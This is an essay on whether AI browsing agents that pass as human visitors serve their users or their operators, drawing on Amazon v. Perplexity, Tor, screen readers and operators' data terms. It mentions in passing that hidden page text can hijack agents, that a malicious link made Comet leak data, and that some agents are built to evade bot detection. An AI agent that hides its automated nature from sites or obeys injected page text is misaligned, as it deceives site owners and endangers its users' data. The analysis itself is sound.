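# Whether concealing AI agents from websites serves the user or the company that runs the agent

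## Who takes part in an agent's visit and what a disguise hides

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, choosing each step based on the last. On the web, it opens pages, compares what they offer, fills in forms and sometimes pays. Many agents do this without identifying themselves as software, and companies disagree sharply about whether they should. PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* reports that in November 2025 the AI company Perplexity argued that a person's agent should be indistinguishable from that person, so that no business can discriminate against people for the software they choose. Amazon answered that outside agents must operate openly in its store and respect its decision on whether to admit them. Critics of disguise also suspect the company's motive, because a website cannot refuse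 or charge a company whose software it does not detect, so the company may gain more than the user.

An agent's visit to a website involves three parties. The user is the person who gives the agent its task. The operator is the company that makes the agent and runs the servers it depends on. The site is the website the agent visits, together with the business behind it. Ordinary browsing has no operator in this sense. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, but its servers don't choose which link the user follows next. With most agents, the operator's servers make that choice, and they must receive the page's contents to do so.

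### Where the browser runs

An AI browser, such as Perplexity's Comet, runs on the user's device and has a built-in agent. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (McSherry, Noble and Crocker, 2026), a court filing in support of Perplexity by that digital-rights group (EFF) and four other organisations, divides Comet into an ordinary browser on the user's computer, an Assistant that works inside the browser, and Perplexity's AI systems on the company's servers. If the user asks for paper towels, the browser requests a page from the shop and displays it. The Assistant reads the page and sends information about it to Perplexity's servers, along with the user's request and perhaps some browsing history. The servers, which never contact the shop, work out the next action and send it back. The browser performs it, and the loop starts again.

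Descriptions differ on how much of the page the agent sends. The brief describes limited information. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that heard Amazon's case against Perplexity, said the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser view and sends those (quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026). A screenshot of a checkout page may well include a delivery address. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, an essay by a former Mozilla technologist, says that when the model runs on a company's servers, most if not all of what the agent sees goes there.

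According to the brief, however, Comet keeps passwords on the device. After a login, the shop gives the browser a cookie, a string of characters that the browser sends back with later requests so that the shop recognises the account. The model never needs to see the cookie, because it only has to tell the browser which page to open and the browser attaches the cookie itself. The operator can therefore direct a logged-in visit without having the password or the cookie.

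A cloud-run agent's browser runs on the operator's computers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's ChatGPT agent as working in a hosted virtual computer with a virtual browser. The site sends the page to the operator's machine, and the user sees what the operator passes on. If the task needs a login, the cookie is also stored in the operator's browser. The site receives requests from a network address that belongs to the operator or its hosting company, whereas Comet's requests appear to come from the user's home connection, according to the Index's *Comet* entry.

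Where the browser runs determines whose address the site sees and where the cookie is stored, but not who is in charge. Educated Guesswork gives good reasons not to assume that the user controls an AI browser and the operator controls a cloud-run agent. Perplexity could ship a smaller model that runs entirely on the user's machine, and a shop would see no difference. An operator can also update a browser remotely, and nothing in the basic design stops it from sending the browser commands unrelated to anything the user asked for. The essay does not accuse Perplexity of doing so.

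### The name a browser gives

Every request for a page normally carries a line of text in which the browser names itself. This is the User-Agent string, and MDN's *User-Agent*, a reference page for web developers, defines it as the line that lets a server identify the application, its version, its vendor and the operating system. One might expect Google Chrome's string to read "Chrome" and a number. With the version numbers and the operating system taken out, it reads:

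`Mozilla AppleWebKit (KHTML, like Gecko) Chrome Safari`

Most of this is imitation, a practice about as old as the commercial web. In the 1990s, the Netscape browser could display things that its rival Mosaic could not, so developers built two versions of their pages and gave the better one to any browser whose user-agent string began with "Mozilla", Netscape's name for itself. Microsoft's Internet Explorer could also display the better pages, and according to *A brief history of the User-Agent string*, Microsoft had it claim to be Mozilla to get them. hsivonen.fi's *Browser Sniffing History in the Chrome UA String* explains that Chrome's string includes "like Gecko" so that sites looking for Firefox's engine don't treat Chrome as outdated, and "Safari" for site administrators who look for Apple's browser by name.

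Opera and Microsoft's Edge send nearly the same string as Chrome and add a short tag of their own, "OPR" or "Edg". Vivaldi and Brave, two smaller browsers built from the same open-source code as Chrome, called Chromium, often leave out the tag. Educated Guesswork thinks sites that treat these browsers differently from Chrome mostly do so by mistake, and regards Comet's use of Chrome's string as part of the same custom. That is a fair account of how the custom arose. But while Vivaldi's makers wanted pages to work, an agent's operator has a further reason to look like Chrome, which is that the site will then take the agent for a person.

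So a Chrome-like string proves little, because the agent's true name may appear elsewhere in the string or the request. The string that Google publishes for its own cloud-run agents contains "Chrome", but also "Google-Agent" and a link to a page about it. (Google introduced the name in March 2026, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Adds Google-Agent User Agent* (2026).) For *ChatGPT agent's user-agent*, Willison (2025) had ChatGPT agent visit a page that logged every line of the request. The User-Agent string was that of plain Chrome on a Mac, but another line gave the system as Linux, which at first looked dishonest to Willison. The request also included a cryptographic signature and the address chatgpt.com, which together let any site confirm where it came from. ChatGPT agent is therefore a declared agent, meaning one that tells the site that it is an agent and whose it is,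 although someone who reads only the string will count it as disguised.

A disguise can be a false label or a missing one. HUMAN Security, which sells bot detection, found that Comet and OpenAI's browser Atlas gave their brand as "Google Chrome" in a separate list that browsers make available to sites. That entry was false, because Google Chrome is another company's product. The list also included "Chromium", which was true.

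Atlas is also an example of the missing label. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close the browser on 9 August (Stan, *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, 2026). Some of its agent features were to move to an extension for Google Chrome (MediaPost, *OpenAI Shutters Its Browser Amidst Major Changes*, 2026). An agent that works inside Chrome can truthfully send Chrome's user-agent string, but the site gets no sign that software is doing the clicking. Even if the string truthfully said "Comet", the site couldn't tell from it whether an agent was acting, since people also use Comet by hand.

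Staufer and colleagues reviewed documentation on how 30 widely used agents identified themselves at the end of 2025. Seven published stable User-Agent strings and IP address ranges that a site could check. Six used Chrome-like strings from home or local IP addresses. For 21, the researchers found no documented practice of disclosing by default that an AI was at work. They did not test the agents, so some of the 21 may disclose more than their documentation says.

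### What the shop and the operator each find out

A site's operator may not know who the person is, that software is choosing, or which company runs the software. People who compare an agent's disguise to a privacy tool usually mean that it hides the person's identity. Whether it does depends on the visit. At the appeal hearing, Amazon's lawyer gave the example of a user who tells the agent to buy a 12-pack. Here the 12-pack is paper towels, and the shopper is logged in and uses an AI browser in the second and third rows.

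| How the shopper buys | What the shop learns | What the operator learns |
|---|---|---|
| By hand, in an ordinary browser | Account, delivery address, payment, order, and the products viewed on the way | Nothing, as there is no operator |
| Through a disguised agent | The same, with the agent's clicks recorded as the shopper's own | The request, the content of the pages the agent read, and the purchase |
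| Through a declared agent | The same, and also that software chose and whose software it was | The request, the content of the pages the agent read, and the purchase |

The disguise only keeps the shop from knowing that software chose the towels and whose software it was. The shop knows the shopper equally well in every row, because the cookie identifies the account, and the operator gets the same things with or without the disguise.

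Hiding the agent can still benefit the shopper. PPC Land puts Amazon's advertising revenue at $56 billion a year, which depends on people looking at sponsored products. An agent can skip those and rank products by the shopper's own preferences, but a shop that recognises the agent can refuse it. Hiding the agent therefore gives the shopper access on the same terms as everyone else, which is a real benefit but a different one from privacy.

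Amazon's reasons go beyond advertising. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter to Perplexity, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) argues that a shop needs to recognise agents so that it can restrict those that put customers' data at risk. The worry has some basis, since hidden text on a web page can hijack an agent. Kaba also complains that Comet did not let shoppers add a product to a delivery already on its way. The user bears that loss, though it is small for a purchase like paper towels.

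Someone who reads a news article in an ordinary browser without logging in gives the publisher a network address, a User-Agent string and other technical traits, but no name. Again, no operator is involved. If a disguised AI browser fetches the article from the reader's home connection, the publisher receives the same information and counts a human reader, though that person may see only a summary. The operator receives the reader's question and some or all of the article.

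With a declared cloud-run agent the operator receives the question and the whole article. The publisher sees the operator's name and the operator's address, and the reader's own address does not appear at all. So the reader has more privacy from the publisher with the declared agent than with the disguised one. The protection comes from the detour through the operator's computers, and an honest label does nothing to weaken it. (The operator, of course, knows who asked.)

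An agent that declares itself risks being blocked. Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* describes a test of the fetcher that OpenAI uses to retrieve pages for ChatGPT. The fetcher stopped when robots.txt, the file in which a site lists which automated visitors may fetch which pages, disallowed the visit, and it also stopped when it met a block page. Google's fetchers generally ignore robots.txt when a user has asked for the page, but they identify themselves, so a publisher can still block them. A publisher might also prefer to charge the agent's operator, which it cannot do if it mistakes the agent for a human reader. Cloudflare, which sells sites the means to block bots, says in *Building an open Agentic Internet* that it wants a web that is "payable" for agents.

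### Five questions to put to a disguise

Whether a particular disguise serves the user or the operator depends on the answers to these questions.

1. Who controls the agent? For Comet, EFF answers that users operate the tool. Educated Guesswork objects that traffic from a user's computer need not mean that the user directs it. It helps to ask who can change the software, and whose servers choose the next step.

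2. What does the site not learn? It may be the person's identity, the presence of software, or the name of the operator. A disguise that hides only the operator's name needs some other defence than the user's privacy.

3. What does the operator learn, and what may it do with it? Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025), in *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, a study by Perplexity and Harvard researchers, drew on hundreds of millions of anonymised interactions with Comet, which gives an idea of how much an operator can hold. Kaba's letter claims that Perplexity's terms let it collect even passwords, while the EFF brief insists that passwords never leave the device. Both may be right, since a company's terms can permit more than its software does.

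4. What would happen if the agent declared itself? If the site would serve it anyway, the disguise gains the user little. If the site would refuse or charge, it matters whether the user or the operator would bear the loss.

5. Who pays if a site catches it? Amazon says that it has spent money on tracing and blocking Comet. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (the US federal law against unauthorised access to computers), it was probably the user who visited Amazon's store, and not Perplexity. That was a victory for the operator. But a footnote leaves Amazon free to regulate its own customers through its terms of service, and the law professor Eric Goldman, in comments appended to McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, asks where that leaves Perplexity's users. The person who wanted the towels may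 turn out to carry the legal risk of a disguise that the operator designed.

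## Tools the user controls: Tor Browser, screen readers, ad blockers and self-run agents

Defenders of disguised agents often compare them to tools that are clearly on the user's side. In Mozilla's vision for the web, which Educated Guesswork quotes with approval, people can use assistive technology without having to ask a site's permission, and can block trackers if they want to. Perplexity relies on the same idea when it calls Comet the user's agent. The comparison works only if those tools serve their users and a disguised agent conceals the same kind of thing as they do. Some of the tools serve their users very well, but others serve them badly. The best-known privacy tool is close to the opposite of a disguised shopping agent in what it conceals.

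### Tor hides the person and reveals the category

Tor Browser is a modified version of Firefox that sends its traffic through a sequence of three volunteer-run computers, called relays. As Khattak, Fifield and colleagues describe in *Do You See What I See?* (2016), the software on the user's device picks the relays at random, favoring those that can carry more traffic, and encrypts the request so that each relay learns only where the request came from and where it goes next. The first relay sees the user's network address but not the site, and the last, called the exit, contacts the site without knowing who asked. The site sees the exit's address instead of the user's.

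A site can also recognise people by their browser's settings, so Tor Browser makes those as uniform as it can across users. The Tor Project's *Understanding browser fingerprinting* says that the browser opens its window at a width that is a multiple of 200 pixels and a height that is a multiple of 100. Its User-Agent string reports every version of Windows as Windows 10 and every Linux system as the same generic Linux. Users can't choose to imitate a different system, because that choice would make them easier to tell apart.

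Tor Browser sends false labels, as someone defending Comet's Chrome string could fairly point out. But those labels make Tor users look like one another, not like people who aren't using Tor. *Limitations of the Tor network*, a page from Tails, an operating system built around Tor, states explicitly that the protection doesn't work by making Tor users blend in with ordinary internet users.

The Tor Project, a US non-profit, develops Tor Browser. According to its *Privacy Policy for Tor Browser for Desktop, Tor Browser for Android* (2025), the browser has no user accounts or telemetry and does not collect network addresses or browsing history. Bookmarks and saved passwords stay on the device. The organisation does take limited measurements of how the network is running, which it says cannot identify anyone.

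Tor Browser's privacy policy is more credible than a bare promise because anyone can read the code and the system works without a central server that receives both the user's identity and the page they visit. An AI browser with a hosted model can't be built that way, because the operator's servers need the page to choose the next step.

The Tor Project also tells websites which visitors are using Tor. *Changes to the Tor Exit List Service* (irl, 2020), a post on its blog, describes a downloadable list of exit addresses and a lookup service that a site can query as each visitor arrives. One reader called this "SO BAD" because it helps sites shut Tor users out. A reply, apparently from the Tor Project, argued that sites that want to block Tor will do so anyway, and tend to do it clumsily, for instance by blocking every relay in the public directory, including those that never contact a website.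 Another reply said that if a website wishes to block Tor users, "we should allow them to do that". It said the Tor Project would try to persuade the site's operators to change their minds, but that getting round the block by technical means was "not going to win us friends".

Tor gives up less by being open than it may seem to, because its relays have to be listed somewhere for the software to find them, and a determined site could work out which ones are exits. Still, the Tor Project chose to make this easier for sites when it could have made it harder.

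Tor does disguise its traffic in countries that censor the internet, where it offers unlisted entry relays, known as bridges, and tools that make the traffic look like something else. These hide the use of Tor from a government or internet provider between the user and the site. They don't change how the traffic leaves the network, so the site can still recognise it, whereas a disguised agent deceives the site itself.

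A disguised agent in a logged-in shop account hides that the visitor is software, although the shop knows which customer the account belongs to. Tor does the reverse, hiding who is visiting while letting the site see what kind of visitor it has. Someone who logs in to a shop through Tor also gives up most of that protection, because the shop then knows the account, though still not the location, as the Tor Project's *Most Frequently Asked Questions* points out. Tor is good evidence that hiding a person can be legitimate, but it doesn't support hiding the software of a person the site already knows. If anything, the Tor Project's conduct counts against doing so.

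### What recognition costs Tor users

Websites can recognise Tor users, and some block them or make access harder. Three studies have tried to measure how often this happens. In 2015, Khattak and colleagues scanned the home pages of the 1,000 most popular websites through every Tor exit. They counted a block when a page loaded normally without Tor but returned an error through it. Singh, Nithyanand and colleagues (2017), in *Characterizing the Nature and Dynamics of Tor Exit Blocking*, argued that this method missed a lot of blocking, partly because a block page doesn't always return an error code. They used a real browser and looked for CAPTCHAs as well as outright refusals. Pingle and Roos, in *Measuring accessibility of popular websites while using Tor*, a bachelor's thesis at TU Delft from about 2021, compared a home connection in the Netherlands with four Dutch exits and counted a site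 only if all four exits had problems with it.

| Measurement | Pages tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Khattak and colleagues | Home pages of the top 1,000 sites | At least 3.67% of sites blocked Tor |
| Singh and colleagues | Home pages of the top 500 sites | 20% of page loads met a block or an obstacle |
| Pingle and Roos | Home pages of the top 1,000 sites | 25.8% of sites treated Tor users worse |
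| Pingle and Roos | The same, with three further pages per site | 31.7% of sites treated Tor users worse |

The table does not establish a steady rise, because each team used a broader or different definition of blocking, and Singh and colleagues counted page loads where the others counted sites. The later studies do show that access to a home page is a poor guide to access to the rest of the site. Khattak and colleagues had already seen a sign of this at Google, whose home page opened for every exit while its search results were blocked for between 23% and 40% of them, depending on the day. Singh and colleagues found more discrimination when they tried to search or log in, which a shopping agent needs to do. In the Delft thesis, shops and financial sites were the worst, with 40% of them treating Tor users worse through all four exits.

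Sites have reason to block Tor because thousands of people share each exit, so one person's attack damages the reputation of everyone behind the same address. Singh and colleagues cite a report by Akamai, which delivers web pages for many large companies, showing that a request from a Tor address was 30 times more likely to be an attack than a request from elsewhere. The same report found that Tor users were just as likely as other visitors to buy something, so a shop that blocks them all loses good customers. Singh and colleagues also found that 7% of the commercial blacklists they studied added Tor exits soon after they appeared, before anyone could misuse them.

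This evidence supports the case for keeping agents hidden. A site may refuse visitors who say they belong to an unpopular group because of what others in that group have done, and shoppers who use a declared agent would share a reputation with everyone else who uses it. But disguise may not be the only remedy. Most of the attacks that came through Tor involved a high volume of traffic, and Singh and colleagues argue that sites could stop those without turning away everyone else. Sites could likewise limit how fast agents act, provided they can tell which visitors are agents.

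### Why a site can't see a screen reader

Screen readers are a better precedent for hidden software, because websites normally can't detect them. The browser builds a description of each page, called the accessibility tree, which lists the headings, links, buttons and text. The screen reader gets this description through the operating system and turns it into speech or braille. All of this happens on the user's device, and the browser doesn't report it to the site. When the user opens a link through the screen reader, the browser requests the page just as it would after a mouse click. A site's operator might suspect a screen reader from someone's keyboard use, but many sighted people navigate by keyboard too.

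A screen reader doesn't require a false label, because the User-Agent string names the browser, which is what contacts the site. One can make a similar argument for an agent inside an AI browser, and some agents read pages through the accessibility tree that screen readers use.

Screen reader users may not want this invisibility. *Screen Reader User Survey #5 Results* (2014), from the web accessibility organisation WebAIM, drew 1,465 responses. It found that 78.4% would be very or somewhat comfortable with letting websites detect their screen reader, rising to 86.5% if detection led to a more accessible site. Among people who used a screen reader because of a disability, 55.4% were "very comfortable" with detection, compared with 31.4% of other respondents. WebAIM notes that the sample was not controlled, so these are the views of the people who chose to answer.

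The survey results dismayed accessibility specialists. In *why screen reader detection on the web is a bad thing* (Zehe), a browser-maker's representative who uses assistive technology called them rather shocking and thought they should have been the reverse. *On Screen Reader Detection* (Roselli, 2014) objected that the survey had asked the wrong question. A draft standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets many of the web's technical standards, had proposed a way for sites to detect screen readers. Web Axe's *Clearing Up Summary* opposed the proposal because it threatened privacy and because developers would use it to build separate text-only sites, an approach that had already failed once.

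The survey gives that worry some support. Where a site offered a text-only or screen reader version, 29% of respondents seldom or never used it. The question about better accessibility also assumed that the site would use the information well. In a later exchange in WebAIM's *E-mail List Archives*, a defender of the survey agreed that it had not explained the ways sites might use the data, many of which would make things worse for users, but still thought the results were rather definitive.

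I would be easy to take from these figures that users don't mind being recognised, which goes too far.

The survey suggests that many people would accept recognition in return for something, but a sizeable minority, 11%, remained uncomfortable even when promised a better site. This favours a setting that lets each user choose whether to hide their agent. An operator that hides every agent by default makes that choice for all its users.

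Screen reader users also have a direct interest in AI agents. WebAIM didn't repeat the detection question in its *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results* (2026), but 40.6% of the 1,780 respondents said they commonly use AI for guidance in an online task, and 37.1% use it to summarise pages or documents. A shop that refuses all agents will turn away some customers who can't easily use it without one. Declaring an agent would not expose these customers' disability, since most people who use agents have none, but it could lead sites to block them.

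### Ad blockers and the interests of their makers

Ad blockers, like shopping agents but unlike screen readers, cost the site money. They run on the user's device and remove advertisements or stop the browser from fetching them. Publishers often try to detect ad blockers and ask readers to switch them off.

Educated Guesswork applies Amazon's argument to ad blockers. If a site's terms forbade them, the site could, by the same reasoning, block Brave, a browser with a built-in ad blocker, and sue its maker because the User-Agent string doesn't say "Brave". This is probably the best argument for letting software withhold its identity. If every program had to identify itself truthfully to every site, each site could block tools that its visitors have good reason to use.

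But the maker of such a tool may not always act for the user. The German company eyeo makes Adblock Plus, which has let some advertisements through since 2011 under a programme called Acceptable Ads. The ads must meet rules on size, placement and labelling. The setting is on by default, though users can turn it off. Smaller participants pay nothing, while those that gain more than ten million extra ad views a month pay eyeo a fee, normally 30% of the additional revenue.

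eyeo can reasonably defend the fees because they support a free product, it publishes the arrangement, and paying advertisers must still follow the rules. But eyeo still earns money from the companies whose ads its users installed the software to avoid, and it earns more when fewer users change the default. An agent's operator could face the same temptation if shops began to pay for a place in the agent's recommendations.

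Avast is a much worse case. In February 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged that the antivirus maker had collected people's browsing data through its security programs and browser extensions, and sold it through its subsidiary Jumpshot to more than 100 other companies between 2014 and 2020. Avast had told users its products would protect them from online tracking. The FTC's order required Avast to pay $16.5 million and banned it from selling browsing data from Avast-branded products for advertising.

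The same Avast software could thus have hidden a user better from websites while exposing them more to Jumpshot's customers. An agent's operator can learn more than Avast did, because it receives the user's request in plain words along with the page. How operators may use this information depends on their terms.

### What browser designers expect of a user agent

Engineers have called the browser a "user agent" for decades, and some have tried to define what that name obliges a browser's maker to do. The Internet Architecture Board's RFC 8890, *The Internet is for End Users* (2020), asks writers of internet standards to favour end users when interests conflict. The W3C's design principles give writers of web standards a similar rule. Neither document is a law that a user could enforce against a company.

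Robin Berjon, who has worked on privacy at the W3C, went further in the essay *The Fiduciary Duties of User Agents* (2021). A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or a trustee, must act in the interest of a person who depends on them and can't easily check their work. Berjon argues that users depend on their browsers in this way. The W3C's text on web user agents likewise sets out duties of protection, honesty and loyalty. Protection covers the user's data as well as the device, so encrypting the data is not enough if the maker collects more than it needs. Honesty means giving users the information they need to make their own choices. Loyalty means putting the user's interest ahead of everyone else's, including the software maker's.

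Tor Browser does well on all three. Acceptable Ads is reasonably honest but strains loyalty, and Avast, on the FTC's account, failed at everything.

A user agent owes these duties to the user, so a browser could send a site a false name without breaking any of them, and they don't settle whether the disguise is fair to the site. But an operator that defends its disguise by calling its product a user agent should meet them. Honesty would require it to tell shoppers that the shop forbids undeclared agents and may hold the customer responsible. Loyalty would require it to let shoppers declare the agent if they would rather not take that risk, even if the operator then had to pay the shop for access.

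### An agent without an operator

The user's case for disguise is easiest to judge when no company runs the agent. Browser Use, an open-source library that lets a language model control a browser, can run on a person's own computer with a local model. If the user turns off any usage reporting, the pages the agent reads aren't sent beyond that computer. The user can read the code, change it, or refuse an update. Local models are weaker than the best hosted ones, and few people will inspect the code, but nobody else chooses what the agent does next.

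If this agent buys the paper towels from a logged-in account and sends Chrome's usual User-Agent string, the argument from free choice applies in full. The user picked the software, benefits from skipping the sponsored products, and bears the loss if the shop closes the account. There is no operator who could avoid a fee. The privacy argument is as weak as it was for Comet.

Privacy matters more for someone who reads the news without logging in. Fully declaring a self-run agent would mean naming the private individual who runs it. If the agent signed its requests with its own key, every site it visited could recognise that key. Even a truthful but unusual program name might single the reader out, which is why Tor Browser gives all its users the same few labels. So the owner has a privacy reason not to declare the agent in full that a company with millions of users doesn't have.

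Tor's practice suggests a compromise in which all self-run agents send the same label, identifying them as automated without identifying anyone. But the worst users would give the label a bad reputation, much as they do with Tor's exit nodes, and anyone tired of being blocked could remove it with a small change to the code. To prevent removal, a site would need proof of what software the visitor is running, known as attestation. Educated Guesswork describes attestation as a serious threat to the open web because a site could then shut out any program it didn't approve of.

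Websites still have some reasons to object when users run their own agents. A shop loses advertising revenue, hidden text on a page can hijack the agent, and one person can run fifty copies at once. Educated Guesswork doubts that Amazon would object less if Comet used a local model, which suggests that Amazon's objection is not only about which company receives the data.

If the user connects the same software to a hosted model, the model's provider receives the pages, so the user can no longer assume that the contents of the visit stay private. The agent still runs in the user's browser, and the user still decides how it identifies itself. Concealment remains largely the user's concern, because the provider earns its fee whichever shop the agent visits, and the user can switch to another provider, which leaves the provider with little stake in whether a particular shop recognises the agent.

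A person who runs the free version of Browser Use at home risks only their own access to a site. Its makers also sell a hosted version, and advertise browsers designed to avoid detection as one of its features. In that version, the company runs the browsers. It has an operator's usual reason to hide them, because a site that recognised them could refuse all of its customers at once.

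## What companies behind AI browsers keep from a visit

The company behind a hosted agent has to see a page for the agent to use it, but doesn't have to keep it afterwards. To buy the paper towels, the model needs the shopper's request, the text or a picture of the current page, and a record of the steps it has taken. A cloud-run agent also has to hold the shop's cookies while the login lasts. Once the order has gone through, the operator could delete everything except the confirmation.

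Copilot Vision lets Microsoft's AI assistant look at images of the user's screen. Microsoft says it doesn't keep the images after the session or train its models on them, although it may save a text transcript.

OpenAI keeps more. One of its agents, Codex, can work in the user's own copy of Chrome through an extension. According to OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*, the company has no separate, complete record of what happens in the browser. It stores browsing activity only when it becomes part of the context, the material the model works from during a task. This includes page text, screenshots, summaries and the model's commands. The rule protects pages the user opens by hand but does little for pages the agent opens, because the agent has to bring a page into its context to act on it.

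An agent may also see more than its task requires. Anthropic warns that its assistant, Claude, takes screenshots of the active tab when the user opens the Claude side panel in Chrome. If that tab shows a bank statement, Claude sees it, even if the user opened the panel to ask about something else.

### The operators' terms

The table below compares four operators. The OpenAI column draws on OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*, from about August 2026, and its *Data controls in ChatGPT*, from November. The Google column draws on the privacy notice for the Gemini assistant (Google, 2026) and on two ConductAtlas summaries of that notice, *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and *Google Gemini · Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). The Anthropic column draws mainly on Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and *What Personal Data May Be Processed by Computer Use?*, which covers Claude's ability to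 operate a computer by looking at the screen.

Perplexity's column combines three sources. The news report *Perplexity launches Privacy Snapshot for Comet AI browser* covers Comet itself. The terms for Perplexity accounts in general come from Gomez's older help page, *How long does Perplexity retain my search history*, and from Proton, a competitor that sells privacy software.

| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | Perplexity |
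|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of terms | August and November 2026 | March and May 2026 | Help pages as of December 2026 | November 2025 for Comet, undated for accounts |
| How long the data lasts | ChatGPT agent's chats, browsing history and screenshots: until the user deletes them, then up to 90 days | Gemini chats: 18 months by default, and up to three years for some that reviewers have read | Chats: until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days. Computer-use screenshots: up to 30 days | "Personal" Comet queries: 30 days. Account data: while the account is active, then up to 30 days |
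| Training on personal accounts | On by default | Yes, while the Keep Activity setting is on | If the user allows it | On by default |
| Human access | Authorised staff and contractors | Reviewers, even with Keep Activity off | Safety review of flagged chats | Staff have the technical means |
| Business accounts | No training by default | No training or human review without permission | No training by default | No training |

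OpenAI's page on ChatGPT agent is inconsistent about training. According to one passage, OpenAI staff may look at screenshots to improve its models unless the user has opted out, but according to another, the company uses them only if the user has opted in. The November page is clearer, at least for accounts in general. Data sharing is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans until the user turns it off. Even after the user opts out, giving an answer a thumbs up or thumbs down allows OpenAI to train on the entire conversation, which may include screenshots of the checkout if the agent has just been shopping.

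Switching off Google's Keep Activity setting stops Google from using chats to improve its AI models, but Google still uses them to protect itself, its users and the public, partly through human reviewers. It can also still turn chats into anonymised data to improve its services, whatever the user's settings. The three-year figure in the table is less certain than the others because it comes from ConductAtlas, where a language model writes the summaries and no person reads them before publication.

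How long Anthropic keeps data depends largely on whether the user lets the company use it to improve Claude. If the user agrees, Anthropic keeps the data for five years. Anthropic says the data it may train on includes what it collects through Claude for Chrome. Chats in incognito mode are excluded.

Perplexity's terms are the hardest to summarize because they differ between products. In the app directory of the workplace chat service Slack, Perplexity states that it stores data indefinitely and can delete it on request. It keeps some Comet queries for only 30 days. Proton also points out that turning off training affects only later data, so someone who finds the setting after a month of using Comet can't withdraw that month's data.

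Business customers get better terms, mainly on training, but their agents still send pages to the operator. For customers of Workspace, Google's office software suite, *Gemini in Chrome* rules out training on prompts, responses or the contents of the current tab. Some organisations have arranged for Anthropic to retain nothing, but Anthropic now requires them to switch retention on before they can use certain models.

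OpenAI's retired browser Atlas had some of the most careful terms, but they were easy to misread. According to *ChatGPT Atlas*, OpenAI didn't train on the pages users browsed unless they opted in. But a page that a user attached to a question in the sidebar counted as part of the chat, and training on chats was on by default. Atlas could also build "browser memories", which were facts about the user drawn from their browsing. In *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*, OpenAI warns former users that deleting their ChatGPT chats doesn't delete these memories, and that they shouldn't assume uninstalling the browser does.

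Atlas has two successors. One is the browser built into the ChatGPT desktop app, which runs on the user's device and lets people sign in to websites, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. The other runs on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* lists its limits at launch, which are public pages only, with no logins or payments. Those limits would stop it from buying the paper towels, but would also keep it from exposing the shopper's order history to OpenAI. This probably protects users better than any retention period in the table, since an operator can't keep a page that its agent never opened.

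### What traffic tests have found

An operator's terms set out what it may do with data. Researchers find out what an assistant actually sends by recording the traffic that leaves the user's device, using a program that sits between the browser and the internet and can read encrypted requests.

*Big Help or Big Brother?* (Vekaria et al., 2025) audited AI assistants that people add to an ordinary browser as extensions. According to the summary in *Tracking Conversations* (2026), the extensions shared page contents, prompts and identifiers with third-party trackers, outside companies that collect data on people's activity. A shop would not see this sharing when a user visited its site, and most users would not see it either.

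*Tracking Conversations* studies the traffic of the 20 most popular chatbots and reviews earlier audits of ChatGPT add-ons by Wu and colleagues and by Carrillo and colleagues. Those audits found that some add-ons collected data OpenAI had forbidden them to collect. Privacy policies disclosed the collection for only 5.8% of the add-ons' connections to outside services. Outside companies developed the add-ons, so the figure is weak evidence about OpenAI's own honesty, but it is a good reason to check traffic as well as policies.

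The most direct test of a full AI browser appears in *Perplexity Comet leaks your entire browsing history to their servers*, a blog post by a critic of Comet's security. The critic turned off the Assistant and every option in Comet's privacy and security settings, cleared the browsing data, and typed the address of their own website into a new tab without asking the AI anything. Comet sent that address to Perplexity in a request to the service that suggests completions as people type. The critic saw this on version 141 of the browser and again on version 149, on 27 June 2026.

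The test was small, and its author seems to have ties to Brave, a rival browser whose ad-blocking code Comet uses. It covered one visit to one website, so the claim in its title that Comet leaks the "entire" history is an extrapolation, though a plausible one, since nothing about that website was special. The test also doesn't show whether Perplexity stored the address or discarded it. Still, the method is simple enough for anyone to repeat, and the result matters because Perplexity received the address even though the user had switched the agent off. An agent needs the address of a page it is working on, but here it had no task.

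Staufer and colleagues found no documented third-party testing of Comet, although security researchers had shown in 2025 that a malicious link could make the browser extract data from services the user had connected. Agents that run in the cloud are even harder to audit, because a recording made on the user's device misses most of the visit. Their users have to rely mostly on what the operator tells them.

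A complaint filed in a San Francisco federal court on 31 March 2026 alleges that trackers on Perplexity's home page gave Meta and Google full access to people's conversations with its search engine, in violation of California privacy law. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Machine Accused of Sharing Data With Meta, Google* (2026) describes the suit as a proposed class action, so the court had not yet decided whether it could proceed on behalf of all users or whether the allegations were true. The suit concerns Perplexity's search engine, not its Comet browser. If the plaintiffs are right, Perplexity's own retention periods would offer little reassurance, because they don't bind Meta or Google.

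### Advertising

In April 2025, before Comet came out, Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, discussed the browser on a podcast. According to EMARKETER's *Perplexity's Comet browser will track users for hyperpersonalized ads, sponsored content*, collecting data to personalise ads was a primary reason for building it. Srinivas argued that users would probably trust a company that knew them well enough to show them relevant sponsored content, as long as it was "super personalized". Futurism interpreted this as a plan to track people more closely than any earlier browser had.

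Perplexity's advertising business then shrank. The company had begun testing ads in 2024 and late that year hired a head of advertising, who left within nine months. EMARKETER reports that in October 2025 the company said it was no longer accepting new advertisers. By February 2026 it had dropped ads from its search engine. An executive told the Financial Times that ads made users start to question every answer, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity pulls advertising from its search engine*. Perplexity now relies mostly on subscriptions, which cost $20 to $200 a month.

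It would therefore be unfair to describe Comet today as a tool for selling ads. But the executive's explanation was about whether people trust the answers, not how much the company knows about its users. Later management could bring the ads back, and the browsing data would then be as useful as Srinivas expected.

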